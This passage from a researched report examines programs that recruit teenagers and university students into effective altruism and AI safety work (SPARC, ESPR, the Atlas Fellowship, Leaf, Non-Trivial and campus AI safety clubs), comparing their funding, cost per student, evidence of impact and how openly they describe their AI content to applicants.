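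Open Philanthropy intended its first SPARC grant to allow more alumni events, which it thought could increase the camp's effect on students. In 2022 it gave ESPR $4,715,000, by far its largest grant to either camp, and listed a London residency for alumni among the uses. An alumni network may keep students interested until they can start work, especially in places without a university group.

### What the camps cost and who pays

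SPARC's budget is $100,000 to $150,000 a year, or about $3,300 to $5,000 for each of 30 students. Over eleven days, that is about $300 to $450 per student per day. The budget was about $90,000 in 2015, when nearly all the organizers worked for free. The EuroSPARC pilot had up to $6,000 per student, but that also covered instructors' pay and travel, with some left over for CFAR.

SPARC has raised $120,000 from quantitative trading firms, which use mathematics and computers to trade in financial markets. This would cover the whole camp at the low end of its budget and 80 percent of it at the high end. The staff told potential donors on Manifund that they didn't want these firms to be their only sponsors. Trading firms hire many people with the abilities SPARC selects for, so they have their own reasons to want contact with its students. One SPARC staff member works at Hudson River Trading,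 a trading firm.

ESPR names Carina Initiatives as its funder. Carina says its goal is a better system for developing mathematical talent in the United States, so that more children from more communities reach "the frontiers of science and technology". It doesn't mention AI risk, and its goal is quite different from the reasons Open Philanthropy gave for its grants.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Open Philanthropy's stated purpose |
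|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 | More awareness of effective altruism and AI risk |
| 2016 | EuroSPARC pilot | $120,000 | Part of a grant to CFAR, which aimed to bring people into causes such as AI risk |
| 2017 | ESPR | $340,000 | Orienting students to problems the foundation considered important |
| 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 | More awareness of effective altruism and its causes |
| 2019 | ESPR | $510,000 | Growing the community working on global catastrophic risks |
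| 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 | Encouraging work related to effective altruism and longtermism |
| 2022 | ESPR | $4,715,000 | Growing the community working on global catastrophic risks |
| 2024 | SPARC | $180,000 | Operational support, as an "exit grant" |
| 2024 | FABRIC | $1,436,000 and $500,000 | Growing the community working on global catastrophic risks |

The grants add up to about $1.7 million for SPARC and $7.6 million for ESPR and its parent organization. Open Philanthropy has published no reason for ending its support for SPARC. In its 2024 announcement, it wrote only that the money would provide operational support. It was still funding camps for teenagers that year. Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC — General Support* and *FABRIC — Rationality Camp Programs* record two grants to FABRIC in 2024, each lasting two years. The foundation may have judged that SPARC could find money elsewhere,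 as it since has, but that is a guess.

### What the funder hoped for and what applicants read

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that helping SPARC grow could make some of the country's most mathematically talented young people more interested in effective altruism, and so in causes the foundation was likely to support. The next year, it expected ESPR to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact", and Good Ventures' *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* (2017) listed the grant under work to grow the effective altruism community. When Open Philanthropy renewed SPARC's funding in 2018, it repeated its earlier reasoning almost word for word but no longer mentioned AI by name. By 2022, it hoped students would work on ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022). Longtermism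 is the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important things people can do now.

SPARC describes its camp differently to applicants than to donors. Its 2026 home page, *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth*, invites high schoolers to "develop quantitative skills and apply them to the world" and advertises small classes and speakers including academics, CEOs and philanthropists. The page doesn't mention effective altruism or AI safety, and neither did the 2024 version, which used the same wording. None of the sample classes on the camp's website is about AI. But in the Manifund appeal for the 2026 camp, SPARC's staff told donors about its AI safety classes and who teaches them.

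ESPR has told applicants more about its AI content. An earlier advertisement, *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo, apply by June 12th*, listed AI safety in the curriculum alongside cryptography and cognitive science. For 2026, FABRIC instead lists "AI evaluation", which usually means testing what AI systems can do and how safely they behave. A parent might not recognize that as AI safety, but would know the camp covers AI.

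The home pages describe most of the timetable fairly. Students do spend their mornings on statistics and biases, and a home page can't list every class. The instructors also didn't always share the funder's goals, as the arguments at ESPR in 2017 showed. But the organizers knew what the foundation hoped for, because Open Philanthropy noted that SPARC's staff had reviewed its 2016 write-up and ESPR's staff had reviewed the one for their 2019 grant. A junior counselor came closer to the funder's language in *Apply to SPARC 2025!*, telling applicants that the camp was partly about "planting seeds", or exposing students to things that would come back later, but didn't say what those things were. A family could have found out by searching for the grants, which were all public, but SPARC's own website gave them no reason to look.

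## Why did the Atlas Fellowship open, and why did it close?

When the Atlas Fellowship opened in April 2022, it offered about a hundred students $50,000 each as well as a free camp, whereas SPARC and ESPR pay their students nothing. After two summers, co-founder Jonas Vollmer told fellows and their parents in the fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) that there would be no more programs.

### The idea and the money

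Vollmer started Atlas with Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx. In their launch post, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, they argued that many of the world's problems need more talented people, while much of the world's talent is stuck in high school trying to impress colleges like Harvard. They wanted to free exceptional students from worrying about money and prestige so they could do something that mattered. Atlas promised $500 to anyone who nominated a winner who hadn't already applied, according to an outreach guide by Atlas Fellowship (2022). When a reader worried that this would encourage people to overpraise weak candidates, Atlas replied that nominations were only a way to spread the word and played no part in admissions.

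Open Philanthropy gave $5 million in March 2022, through the Centre for Effective Altruism, to help the students "pursue highly impactful careers". The FTX Future Fund, which had launched that February, gave another $5 million. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its staff chose the Atlas grant themselves, and the fund wrote that other funders would mostly have supported the best grants of this type if it had not. So Atlas might well have opened without FTX, perhaps with smaller scholarships.

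FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the Future Fund's staff announced their resignation the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters report. Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $1.8 million in December 2022 and another $2 million in 2023, bringing its total funding for Atlas to $8.8 million.

FTX's bankruptcy estate also tried to recover the company's donations. *Habryka's quick takes* reported that the American arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, had agreed to return all $22.5 million it received from FTX in 2022. A commenter who had read the court papers said that $2.5 million of this had been for Atlas, which is half of what the Future Fund announced. The other half may have gone by another route or never arrived. Another commenter said the settlement would not leave Atlas short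 of money. If so, Atlas was hurt mainly by losing a donor that might have paid for its growth.

For 2023, Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 but still offered a free 11-day camp. The loss of FTX funding is an obvious explanation for the cut, but by the time applications closed, Atlas had also faced public criticism of the earlier $50,000 figure.

### How Atlas chose its fellows

In 2022, applicants first spent up to an hour on a short written form. Those who passed spent three to five hours on a longer one, and the strongest had an interview. The 2023 process was similar, but Atlas lowered the minimum age from 14 to 13 and accepted students up to 19 who hadn't started college.

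Atlas told applicants that it wanted "fresh and weird arguments" rather than polished essays. One question asked whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy our food or our music, and another was a logic puzzle. Aisha studies Brett's genes, Brett studies Carmen's, and Carmen studies Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius lack it, and we don't know about Carmen. Is someone with the gene studying someone without it? The answer is yes, even though we don't know about Carmen. If Carmen has the gene, then Carmen is studying Darius, who lacks it. If Carmen lacks it, then Brett, who has it, is studying Carmen. Solving the puzzle requires checking both cases, but no advanced mathematics.

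Atlas said that a promising applicant would probably have at least three of four traits: intellectual ability, curiosity, an affinity for truth, and agency (finding your own solutions without being told to). Signs of ability included olympiad medals, original research, and an SAT score of at least 1500 out of 1600. Students without such a record could still get in by solving the problems in the application.

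In the 2023 version of *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, Atlas said it selected for "rationality, intelligence, and agency", not agreement with its values. But a finalist who had attended a rationality camp thought even honest answers had to fit the organizers' way of thinking to get attention, and that students from elite schools were better at this kind of writing. The Perse, a private school in Cambridge, England, reported that four of its pupils had won places in the first year, out of about a hundred worldwide.

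The application also introduced AI risk to teenagers who didn't attend the camp. A 2022 fellow recalled that applicants had to analyze an essay on the subject and argue against it. The fellow saw this as a benefit of the large scholarship, because the money gave students a strong reason to read the essay carefully. Atlas was also, in effect, offering minors a chance at $50,000 for engaging with the argument.

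### What happened at the camps

Atlas said it had 111 fellows from 18 countries in 2022. Its tax filing for that year, as quoted in Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, lists 106 students in five programs of 8 to 31 students each, four in Berkeley and one in Britain. The difference could be five fellows who won a scholarship but didn't attend, although Atlas also described the 111 as participants.

Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a copy of the program description, lists four to seven hours of optional workshops and activities a day. Students could practice making rough numerical estimates, study machine learning, fight with foam swords or try to build a working food delivery startup. In the evening they could juggle or play a trading game. One elective covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

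In 2023 Atlas gave the program "a special focus on artificial intelligence" and said so on its website. Applicants who read the site therefore knew more about the camp's AI content than SPARC's applicants could learn from SPARC's home page. Atlas also named Open Philanthropy as its funder on the site.

After the camp, fellows could apply to a fund for projects and startups, get help with college applications, and join eight-week projects with other fellows, such as modeling infectious diseases with a professor's guidance. This support matters when comparing Atlas's costs with those of an ordinary summer camp.

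### The argument over $50,000

In February 2023, a rejected applicant who had attended SPARC publicly questioned whether Atlas was a good use of money. The critic counted $6.74 million in advertised awards: $50,000 for each of 100 fellows, $12,000 for each of 20 students in a separate Indian program, $1,000 for each of 500 finalists, and a $1 million project fund. After allowing for instructors, venues and travel, the critic put the cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow and thought that amount could save more than 20 lives if given to the Against Malaria Foundation.

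The critic doubted that the large award attracted better students. SPARC and ESPR already drew talented teenagers without one, and many of their alumni had gone on to top universities. The critic thought $25,000 might have drawn 80 or 90 percent of the same applicants, and suspected that $5,000 to spend on anything would have drawn just as many good ones. Friends in the program had also told the critic that many fellows' parents could already pay for college.

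A fellow disputed this last point with figures from a poll that Vollmer had run. Of the 50 to 60 fellows who replied, only 7 said their parents were paying for everything and 9 already had a full scholarship, while 36 said that one would help their career or reduce their loans. The critic objected that people had a reason to say yes if they thought the poll might lead to more money. That could have inflated the 36, but it doesn't explain why so few said their parents were paying for everything. The poll suggests that many fellows had a use for the money, though it doesn't show how many would have turned down a smaller award or never applied for one.

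Other defenders thought financial need was irrelevant. One fellow could afford college without help but wanted to spend a year working abroad, possibly unpaid, which the fellow's parents probably wouldn't have funded. Another commenter compared Atlas with the Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 and has some very successful alumni, and argued that $50,000 each could look cheap if Atlas had similar results with people who wanted to do good. This commenter had once sold corporate software to pay for early research and would have valued the financial freedom at the fellows' age.

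Skeptics replied that the Thiel Fellowship already had years of publicity, so a new program with an unusual pitch was unlikely to attract applicants of the same caliber. Thiel fellows are also usually a little older and closer to starting a project. And Atlas limited its scholarship to educational expenses, which was odd if the aim was freedom. Many fellows had spent almost none of the money by early 2023, though the program was less than a year old and the awards didn't expire.

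The best defense of the amount was that attracting one exceptional student would be worth an extra $45,000 if returns to talent are heavy-tailed. A commenter added that if the best candidates came from rich families, Atlas would have to offer more to interest them. This turns the critic's point about wealthy parents into an argument for large awards, but the argument still depends on the money attracting exceptional students who would otherwise stay away, and nobody in the discussion had data on that. One commenter with experience of talent camps doubted that the award improved the applicant pool much, and suggested deciding on scholarships after the camp, when the staff would know the students better. Another thought a large prize might put off or screen out the most committed people, who would come without it.

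A member of the Atlas team declined to answer the post, objecting to its use of leaked documents and to accusations it made against a student. Atlas went on to fill 99 fellowships in 2023 at $10,000 each, so it hadn't needed to offer $50,000 to fill its places. It is harder to say whether the second group was as strong as the first. Comparing the two years' applicants could have helped, although the program was also better known by its second year.

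### What a place at Atlas cost

The critic's estimate was fairly close. Lucidodata's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, which draws on American tax filings, puts Atlas's 2022 spending at $8.1 million, or about $77,000 for each of 106 students. Impala records $6.1 million of that as grants, which would include the scholarships and the smaller awards. The other $2 million comes to about $19,000 per student.

A version of the 2022 accounts on Cause IQ, another site that collects charity filings, shows only $3.5 million in spending. The most likely reason for the difference is timing, because Atlas's later filings counted scholarships as spending when it awarded them, even if students collected the money years later. The higher total is better for calculating the cost of a place, since Atlas owed the money either way.

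In 2023, with much smaller scholarships, Atlas spent $4.5 million on 99 fellows, or about $45,000 each. Its tax filing shows that only 88 attended one of the three camps, and that 134 finalists also received small awards. Excluding grants and scholarships, Atlas spent about $3.4 million, or $39,000 per student at the camps. Premises cost $1.1 million, though Atlas recovered about $364,000 by renting out space. Lawyers and accountants cost another $233,000.

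The table sets these figures beside SPARC's.

| Program | Cost per student | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, 2022 | $77,000 | Scholarships, finalists' awards, camps and all other spending |
| Atlas, 2022, without grants | $19,000 | Camps, staff, premises and administration |
| Atlas, 2023 | $45,000 per fellow | Scholarships, finalists' awards, camps and all other spending |
| Atlas, 2023, without grants | $39,000 per camp student | Camps, staff, premises, college advising and administration |
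| SPARC, 2026 appeal | $3,300 to $5,000 | The yearly cost of running the program, with no scholarships |

Even without scholarships, a place at Atlas cost about 4 to 12 times as much as one at SPARC, depending on the year and the end of SPARC's range used. The comparison is a little unfair to Atlas, because its figures cover a whole organization with year-round staff and a venue, while SPARC has relied heavily on people who organize the camp alongside other jobs. SPARC may also have spent more in the past. Its 2022 grant from Open Philanthropy was worth $350,000 a year, or about $11,700 per student if SPARC spent the grant evenly on two camps of 30. Atlas's cost per student, excluding grants, was 1.6 to 3.3 times that.

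Atlas also spent some of its money preparing to grow. An organization that expects to teach several hundred students a year has reason to hire staff and rent a venue before it has that many. Atlas closed before it could spread those costs over more students.

### Why it closed

In the Atlas Fellowship letter, Vollmer gave three reasons for closing the program. The first was that the funding available for such programs had changed and was unlikely to support the hundreds of students a year he had hoped to reach. At the 2023 cost of $45,000 per fellow, 300 fellows a year would have cost $13.5 million, while Open Philanthropy's last grant was $2 million. Growth might have lowered the cost per fellow, but hardly by enough to close that gap.

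Atlas had not run out of money, however. At the end of 2023 it held $2.9 million in cash and had net assets of about $800,000 after accounting for $3.1 million in grants it still had to pay. It would have needed a new grant to run another summer like the last one. Vollmer wrote that funding was unlikely to support growth, but didn't write that Atlas couldn't continue at its existing size. A smaller, cheaper program may have been possible. Open Philanthropy continued to fund FABRIC's camps for teenagers in 2024.

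Vollmer also wrote that the program had helped exceptional young people take on ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". Earlier results had seemed more encouraging. In surveys right after the 2022 camps and several months later, which more than 80 percent of fellows answered, they rated their satisfaction at 9 out of 10. The typical fellow also reported using reasoning techniques about once a week, up from once a month before the camp. Vollmer's impression was that the experience had been fairly transformative for about 30 percent of fellows. But students can enjoy a camp and think more carefully afterward without starting the kind of project that would justify $77,000. The letter mentions a thorough evaluation of the program's effects but gives no figures from it, so outsiders can't tell how far the results fell short of his hopes.

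The last reason was that AI capabilities were advancing quickly, and Vollmer and other staff thought they would do more good by working on AI safety directly. This is some evidence against the multiplier argument, because Atlas's staff had two years of experience, a well-known program and about a hundred new students each summer, and some of them still judged their own direct work to be worth more than recruiting others. Even if they were right, the same may not be true of recruitment in general, since their choice depended partly on their own skills and on a funding shortage that limited what Atlas could become. But their decision is consistent with short timelines, which would leave new recruits less time to contribute.

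## Do school visits and online courses work as well as camps?

Atlas spent about $39,000 per student on its 2023 camps, not counting scholarships, and SPARC costs at least $3,300 per student. A visiting speaker can reach a whole class in an hour for very little money, and one online course has direct costs of about $110 per graduate. A course like that could have a tenth of a camp's effect on each student and still be a better use of money.

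### Visits to ordinary classrooms

Catherine Low's *High School EA Outreach* (2019) describes several early projects and their results, as reported by the people who ran them. The projects taught effective altruism in general, and AI was at most one topic among many. Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), which started in 2016 and which Low later managed, tried the most approaches.

SHIC first asked university students to set up groups in high schools. It recruited 11 coordinators in six countries, but none started a group. It also asked high school students to teach the course to their friends. Mentors held introductory calls with 98 of these student leaders, but only 82 students at 23 schools completed the survey at the start of the course, and 21 completed the one at the end. SHIC guessed the true numbers were about four times higher. It had hoped the groups' charity fundraisers would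 raise more than SHIC cost to run, but five fundraisers raised $928.

In 2018 SHIC sent paid instructors into schools, mostly around Vancouver. A quarter of the Vancouver schools it contacted booked a workshop, and the instructors taught 2,580 people that year. Bullock and Low report in *A Q1 update and 2018 in review* that 56 percent had a single session of about 80 minutes, and the rest usually had three. Students compared charities and heard about the main cause areas. Afterward they were more likely to choose a cost-effective charity. Of the 20 teachers who answered a survey, 19 were satisfied.

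SHIC cared most about whether students came back. About 18 percent said they were interested in an advanced workshop. SHIC emailed several hundred invitations, five students came to the first workshop, and two of those five came to the second. Bullock and Low acknowledged that teenagers rarely use email and that the second workshop was on a cold, wet Sunday morning near the holidays. SHIC had also mostly avoided the term "effective altruism", partly so that parents and teachers wouldn't worry about recruitment into a movement. This made it harder for interested students to find out more on their own. SHIC suspended the workshops in 2019 because donors wanted to see lasting engagement and its staff thought they could do more good on other projects.

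The other projects included the Run to Better Days, a charity relay whose runners, mostly Australian medical students, gave talks at schools along the way. At Yale, EA group members taught classes to visiting high school students. Low and Jamie Harris, both schoolteachers at the time, taught the SHIC course at their own schools.

| Project | Time with each student | People reached | Results the organizers could trace |
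|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Better Days | One talk of up to 40 minutes | 35,000, mostly high school students | Two listeners strongly influenced, both already at university |
| SHIC student leaders | About six hours for the full course | 82 recorded at the start, 21 at the end | Four students who stayed involved, one of whom was unlikely to have found EA otherwise |
| SHIC workshops | 80 minutes to four hours | 2,580 | Five students at a follow-up workshop |
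| Yale classes | 50 minutes to two and a half hours | About 70 | Favorable surveys but no follow-up |
| Low's courses | 16 hours | 41 | Two students with a lasting interest, one of whom left medicine for microbiology |
| Harris's club | Six hours the first year, most of a school year the second | About 35 at the start, 18 by the end | A fundraiser, but no one took up an offer to discuss careers |

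Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours, who had helped found the relay, calculated that more than five years of full-time work had led three students to join a university group or change careers, and 10 to 20 others to make smaller changes, such as eating less meat. Mayer thought this was poor compared with running a university group. Baxter Bullock, SHIC's co-founder, was more hopeful, arguing that the important effects might appear only years later, when students chose a degree or decided what to do with an inheritance. That is possible, and none of these projects could have detected it. But Low pointed out that if the main effect was to make students more receptive the next time they heard about EA, it would make no difference for the many who never heard about it again.

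Low suggested that a longer program for highly promising students might do better, particularly if it had a strong brand to attract them. The organizations Leaf and Non-Trivial have since built programs much like this.

### Leaf

Leaf began in Britain in 2021 with a residential program. Its organizers contacted about 200 schools, received about 70 applications and accepted 16 students. Harris took over the next year and ran two more residential programs. Three months after the 2023 program, Leaf worked with Michael Noetel to compare accepted applicants with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between the groups.

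Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes the results as disappointing. There was some evidence of positive changes, but less than Harris had hoped for given the cost. Harris guessed that the program was about a third as cost-effective as the 2022 one, and stopped prioritizing residential programs. Leaf didn't publish the size of the effects, so outsiders can't tell whether the study found a small benefit or was too imprecise to find much.

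While waiting for those results, Leaf tried an online history course. Its students reported changing their university and career plans about as often as the residential students had, and their interest in EA grew more. This is the most direct comparison of a camp with an online course in this field, and it favors the online course, which is cheaper. But it relies on students' own reports, and the two programs attracted different applicants.

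Leaf now teaches students aged 15 to 19 online for five weeks, at about five hours a week. Students work through readings and projects and join a weekly discussion. Applicants answer questions about doing good and take a puzzle test. Those accepted score on average at the 91st percentile of adults on the test, a much lower bar than a place at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the winter of 2026, Leaf enrolled 368 of 3,901 applicants, and 320 finished. Families paid about $45,000 in total tuition, although about 40 percent of students paid nothing. Non-Trivial and Leaf's *Help us find and support the world's most talented* reports a surplus of about $10,000, which implies direct costs of about $35,000, or $110 per graduate, excluding the organization's general running costs.

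One of the four courses is "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI", which Leaf (2026) summarizes in a flyer for schools as "Steering powerful technology toward good". The title gives parents a clearer idea of the content than SPARC's home page does. In early 2024, "The Mathematics of Morality" drew five times as many applications as the AI course. But 68 percent of the AI course's top students signed up for further courses, compared with 32 percent in mathematics and history. One of those further courses was adapted from a course called AI Safety Fundamentals.

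Half of the winter 2026 students had seen nothing from EA or a few related sources in the previous three months, so Leaf seems to reach people who are new to these ideas. At the end of the course, 82.5 percent said their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted, and on average they rated the change in their career plans at 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Both figures come from students who had just finished a course they liked. Many 17-year-olds also change their plans over five weeks without a course, and Leaf's survey had no comparison group to measure how many.

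### Non-Trivial

Peter McIntyre, who had worked at 80,000 Hours, launched Non-Trivial's online fellowship for people aged 14 to 20. McIntyre wrote in *Non-Trivial Fellowship* that students would spend eight weeks on a research, policy or business project, with a $500 scholarship each and up to $30,000 in prizes for the best work. Their projects have included forecasting dengue fever and removing particles from the stratosphere after a disaster that blocks sunlight.

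Non-Trivial now runs a larger introductory program before its summer fellowship. In 2026 the introductory program accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants, and the median puzzle score of those accepted was just below the 99.9th percentile of adults. Of these, 417 finished, and another 125 fellowship places ended in a completed project. The two programs together cost about $300,000, or roughly $550 per completion. The fellowship alone probably costs much more per completion. Early in 2025 Non-Trivial estimated that another 100 fellows would cost about $360,000, or $3,600 each, which is within SPARC's range. Teaching online saves the cost of housing and meals, but not of mentors, scholarships and prizes.

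Non-Trivial also reviewed whether its students were forming their own views, especially about effective altruism (EA). It then rewrote its worksheets, added more criticism of EA, and made its prize criteria neutral between causes. The last change suggests the earlier criteria had favored some causes, which would have given students a financial reason to choose them.

Only 36 percent of Non-Trivial's former participants answered its survey about later results, and Non-Trivial considered it too early to judge its effect on the world. In 2026 Non-Trivial and Leaf, which had combined their operations by then, reported on more than 500 alumni whose paths they had traced. Over 40 of them had worked for, organized or held a fellowship with an EA or AI safety organization. The share among all alumni could be much lower, because Leaf alone had more than 3,000 alumni on its mailing list by 2025 and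 people who stay in the field are easier to trace.

Some alumni have gone into politics instead of research. Their affiliations include Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI legislation, and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. One listed achievement is writing AI legislation that became state law. Short timelines are less of an objection to this kind of work, because a teenager can lobby a legislator without waiting for a degree.

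Open Philanthropy had funded Non-Trivial, but Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* (2025) records a final grant of $916,374 to cover two years. Non-Trivial attributed its funding gap to Good Ventures ending its support for all high school programs. Its main grantmaker at Open Philanthropy said Non-Trivial met the foundation's cost-effectiveness standard for this kind of work, so poor results don't seem to have been the reason. Carina Initiatives, which also funds ESPR, has become Non-Trivial's anchor funder.

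### A randomized trial of science programs

Better evidence on camps and online teaching comes from outside AI safety. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, studied three free programs at an elite American technical university: a six-week camp, a one-week camp, and a six-month program that was mostly online, with five days on campus. The programs were for able students from groups underrepresented in science and engineering. In each of three years, the university's outreach office narrowed more than 2,000 applicants to between 600 and 750. A committee ranked the remaining applicants, and a lottery that took account of the rankings decided which program, if any, each was offered.

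Among students offered no place, 52 percent earned a science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) degree within six years of leaving high school, compared with 64 percent for each of the two camps and 55 percent for the online program. The difference between the online program and no offer could easily be due to chance. The online program did nearly as well as the camps at getting students to graduate from elite colleges. Comparing the online program with the camps requires an extra assumption, because all the highest-ranked students got a place somewhere and only lower-ranked students could be left without one. Cohodes and colleagues linked the two groups through the online program, which took both higher- and lower-ranked students.

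So a week away from home can change what a teenager does years later, and in this trial five more weeks added little. But the programs worked mainly by getting students to apply to better colleges. They didn't make STEM more appealing, since after the summer 93 percent of students planned to major in it, whether or not they had gotten a place. A course on AI risk usually has to interest students in a problem they weren't planning to work on, and the trial is much weaker evidence that a week can do that. Many of SPARC's students also don't need encouragement to apply to a top college.

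### Selection or teaching time?

In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Shlegeris wrote that people had been too discouraged by the early failures. One common explanation for those failures is that the projects didn't select their students and taught them for only a few hours. Both parts of this explanation are plausible, but the evidence for each is mixed.

Low's courses are the best evidence that time matters. Two of 41 students developed a lasting interest, while Low's compilation includes no similar case among the 2,580 people at SHIC's workshops. With only 41 students, the underlying rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 17 percent, but even at 1 percent, the workshops would have produced about 26 such students. Part of the gap may reflect record-keeping, because Low's former students stayed in touch and SHIC lost contact with almost everyone. Only 58 of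 662 students started SHIC's three-month survey. Low also came to believe that the courses worked because students already knew their teacher and could get support and reminders afterward, which more hours with a stranger wouldn't provide. Harris's club accomplished much less, even though it met for most of a school year with students who had chosen to come.

There is less evidence on selection. SHIC's instructors had some of their best sessions with academically strong groups, including 14- and 15-year-olds at a high-achieving private school, but they didn't report whether those students were more likely to come back. Leaf's 2023 residential program selected its students and had plenty of time with them, and its results were still disappointing. But they were disappointing relative to the program's high cost, which is a less serious failure than getting almost no results from thousands of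 students.

The school visits were short and open to everyone, while the courses are long and selective, so comparing them can't show whether length or selection explains any difference in results. A proper test would also need short sessions for selected students and long courses for unselected ones. *EA outreach to high school competitors* proposes something like those short sessions, with brief introductions for students in science, debate and philosophy competitions. Leaf already offers something like the long courses for unselected students, since rejected applicants can take its courses on their own, and 657 completed one in the winter of 2026. But those 657 had the persistence to finish alone, so comparing them with the accepted students would be misleading.

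Leaf could instead divide applicants into high and low scorers, then use a lottery to give half of each group the full course and the other half a single session. The difference in outcomes between the halves would measure the effect of the extra teaching. Comparing high and low scorers who had the same teaching would show how well the scores predict outcomes, and Leaf could also see whether the course helped high scorers more.

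Suppose 5 percent of students given a single session later join an AI safety group at university, and the full course doubles that to 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a study comparing the two would need about 430 students in each. A camp with 30 places a year would take more than 14 years to teach 430 students, while Leaf enrolled more than 800 in its two 2026 cohorts.

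A cheaper method uses records that selective programs already have. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) recommends regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability and motivation, so a gap in their later careers would be mostly due to the program. If the rejected applicants entered AI safety almost as often, the program would mainly have been picking people who were already on their way. Thomas-Walters checked 17 AI safety training programs, mostly for older people, and found that none had published any comparison with people who didn't take part. Leaf's 2023 study was therefore more rigorous than anything those 17 had made public, even without the numbers.

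Leaf also has some evidence that applicants near a cutoff are hard to tell apart. In the winter of 2026 it referred 43 graduates to Non-Trivial's introductory program. Non-Trivial had rejected 23 of them before, but accepted them after seeing how well they did at Leaf. In 2025 Leaf said it planned to track which universities and careers its alumni choose. It could also track the applicants it narrowly rejected, if they agreed.

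## How do university groups recruit undergraduates, and do they put pressure on them?

Students who leave a camp or online course still interested in AI safety may find a university club on the subject. The clubs also recruit students who have never heard of AI safety, and former members have accused some clubs of steering newcomers toward a conclusion. The best-known accusations are about EA groups in 2022 and 2023, when separate AI safety clubs were still new.

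### From a mailing list to a research project

A Harvard student who has never thought much about AI risk may well first hear from an AI safety group by email. In the fall of 2022, the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST, now called AISST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) advertised on the mailing lists and course pages of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and asked members to message friends directly. According to the groups' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, they presented the subject mainly as a set of interesting technical problems and secondarily as a way to do good. A classmate is harder to ignore than a poster, but at this stage a student who isn't interested can just not reply.

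Organizers at Georgia Tech also had the most success with mailing lists, sorted by major and degree level. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv recommended looking for first-year students at the year's first club fair, because many of them haven't decided what to do with their lives. A first-year they persuade can also help run the club for several years. But the two organizers wanted graduate students just as much, since graduate students can contribute sooner.

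The Harvard student would next apply to an eight-week reading group, which AISST runs every semester and summer. It has typically had more than 100 applicants a semester and accepted about half. Participants need to know the basics of machine learning. They meet once a week for two hours in the club's office in Harvard Square, with a free lunch or dinner, and a member who has done AI safety research leads the discussion. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* lists these topics:

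- expert forecasts of AI progress
- how developers train language models, and how that could go wrong
- why a good training method may not be enough to guarantee good behavior
- research into the inner workings of neural networks
- current plans for keeping very capable AI safe, and how well they work on today's systems

The third topic, the least familiar to most newcomers, includes goal misgeneralization, where a system behaves well in training but pursues a different goal in new situations. AISST also has a seven-week policy course, described in its *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*. MAIA, the MIT club, has an eight-week course for summer 2026 that covers both technical research and policy. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* promises no work outside the meetings. The two clubs found in 2022 that people understood and discussed the readings better when they read them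 together during meetings.

Many participants don't finish. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative published unusually complete figures for 2025–26, which the table combines across two semesters.

| Course | Applied | Accepted or enrolled | Still attending at or near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, fall 2022 | More than 230 | About 130 | About 60 |
| Georgia Tech, technical, 2025–26 | 238 | About 126 | About 50 percent |
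| Georgia Tech, policy, 2025–26 | 121 | About 43 | About 85 percent |

The MIT sections lost more people than the Harvard ones, which the organizers blamed partly on a late start and the lack of an office. They also noticed that many participants' favorite material, on the inner workings of neural networks, came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many had already left. At Georgia Tech, many people stopped doing the readings and then stopped coming. Losing half the participants suggests that leaving is easy, although some may have left because they felt pressured.

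Undergraduates have about 70 of the 169 places in Georgia Tech's courses. In the fall, when places were scarce, the technical course accepted 27 percent of undergraduate applicants and 53 percent of master's applicants.

If our student finishes the course and seems promising, the organizers will probably take a personal interest. Georgia Tech's organizers call one-to-one conversations "probably your most underused tool" and hold about four a week with new people. They think nobody changes career plans just from reading blogs and listening to speakers. They advise other clubs to concentrate on a few exceptional people, send them to workshops, recommend them for research projects and tell them they would make good organizers. They look for people who change their minds when the evidence changes and are aware of what they don't know. Almost everyone from the club who has gone on to a competitive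 fellowship had expressed interest in AI safety early on, so the conversations may mostly help people who were already inclined to join do so sooner.

Other students get less attention and often stop participating. About 40 people joined Georgia Tech's self-study groups for technical skills, and only two still work with the club. The club also organized six research projects for people who had finished the course, and expects only two to produce something publishable. The organizers noted that students can easily agree to a project and then do very little.

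The most promising students may also go to a retreat or workshop. The Harvard and MIT clubs held two retreats in the fall of 2022 for 85 people in total, with guests from AI companies, safety organizations and Open Philanthropy. Several participants at each retreat said they had become much more likely to pursue a career in AI safety or a related field. The clubs now hold a joint workshop every semester, according to MAIA.

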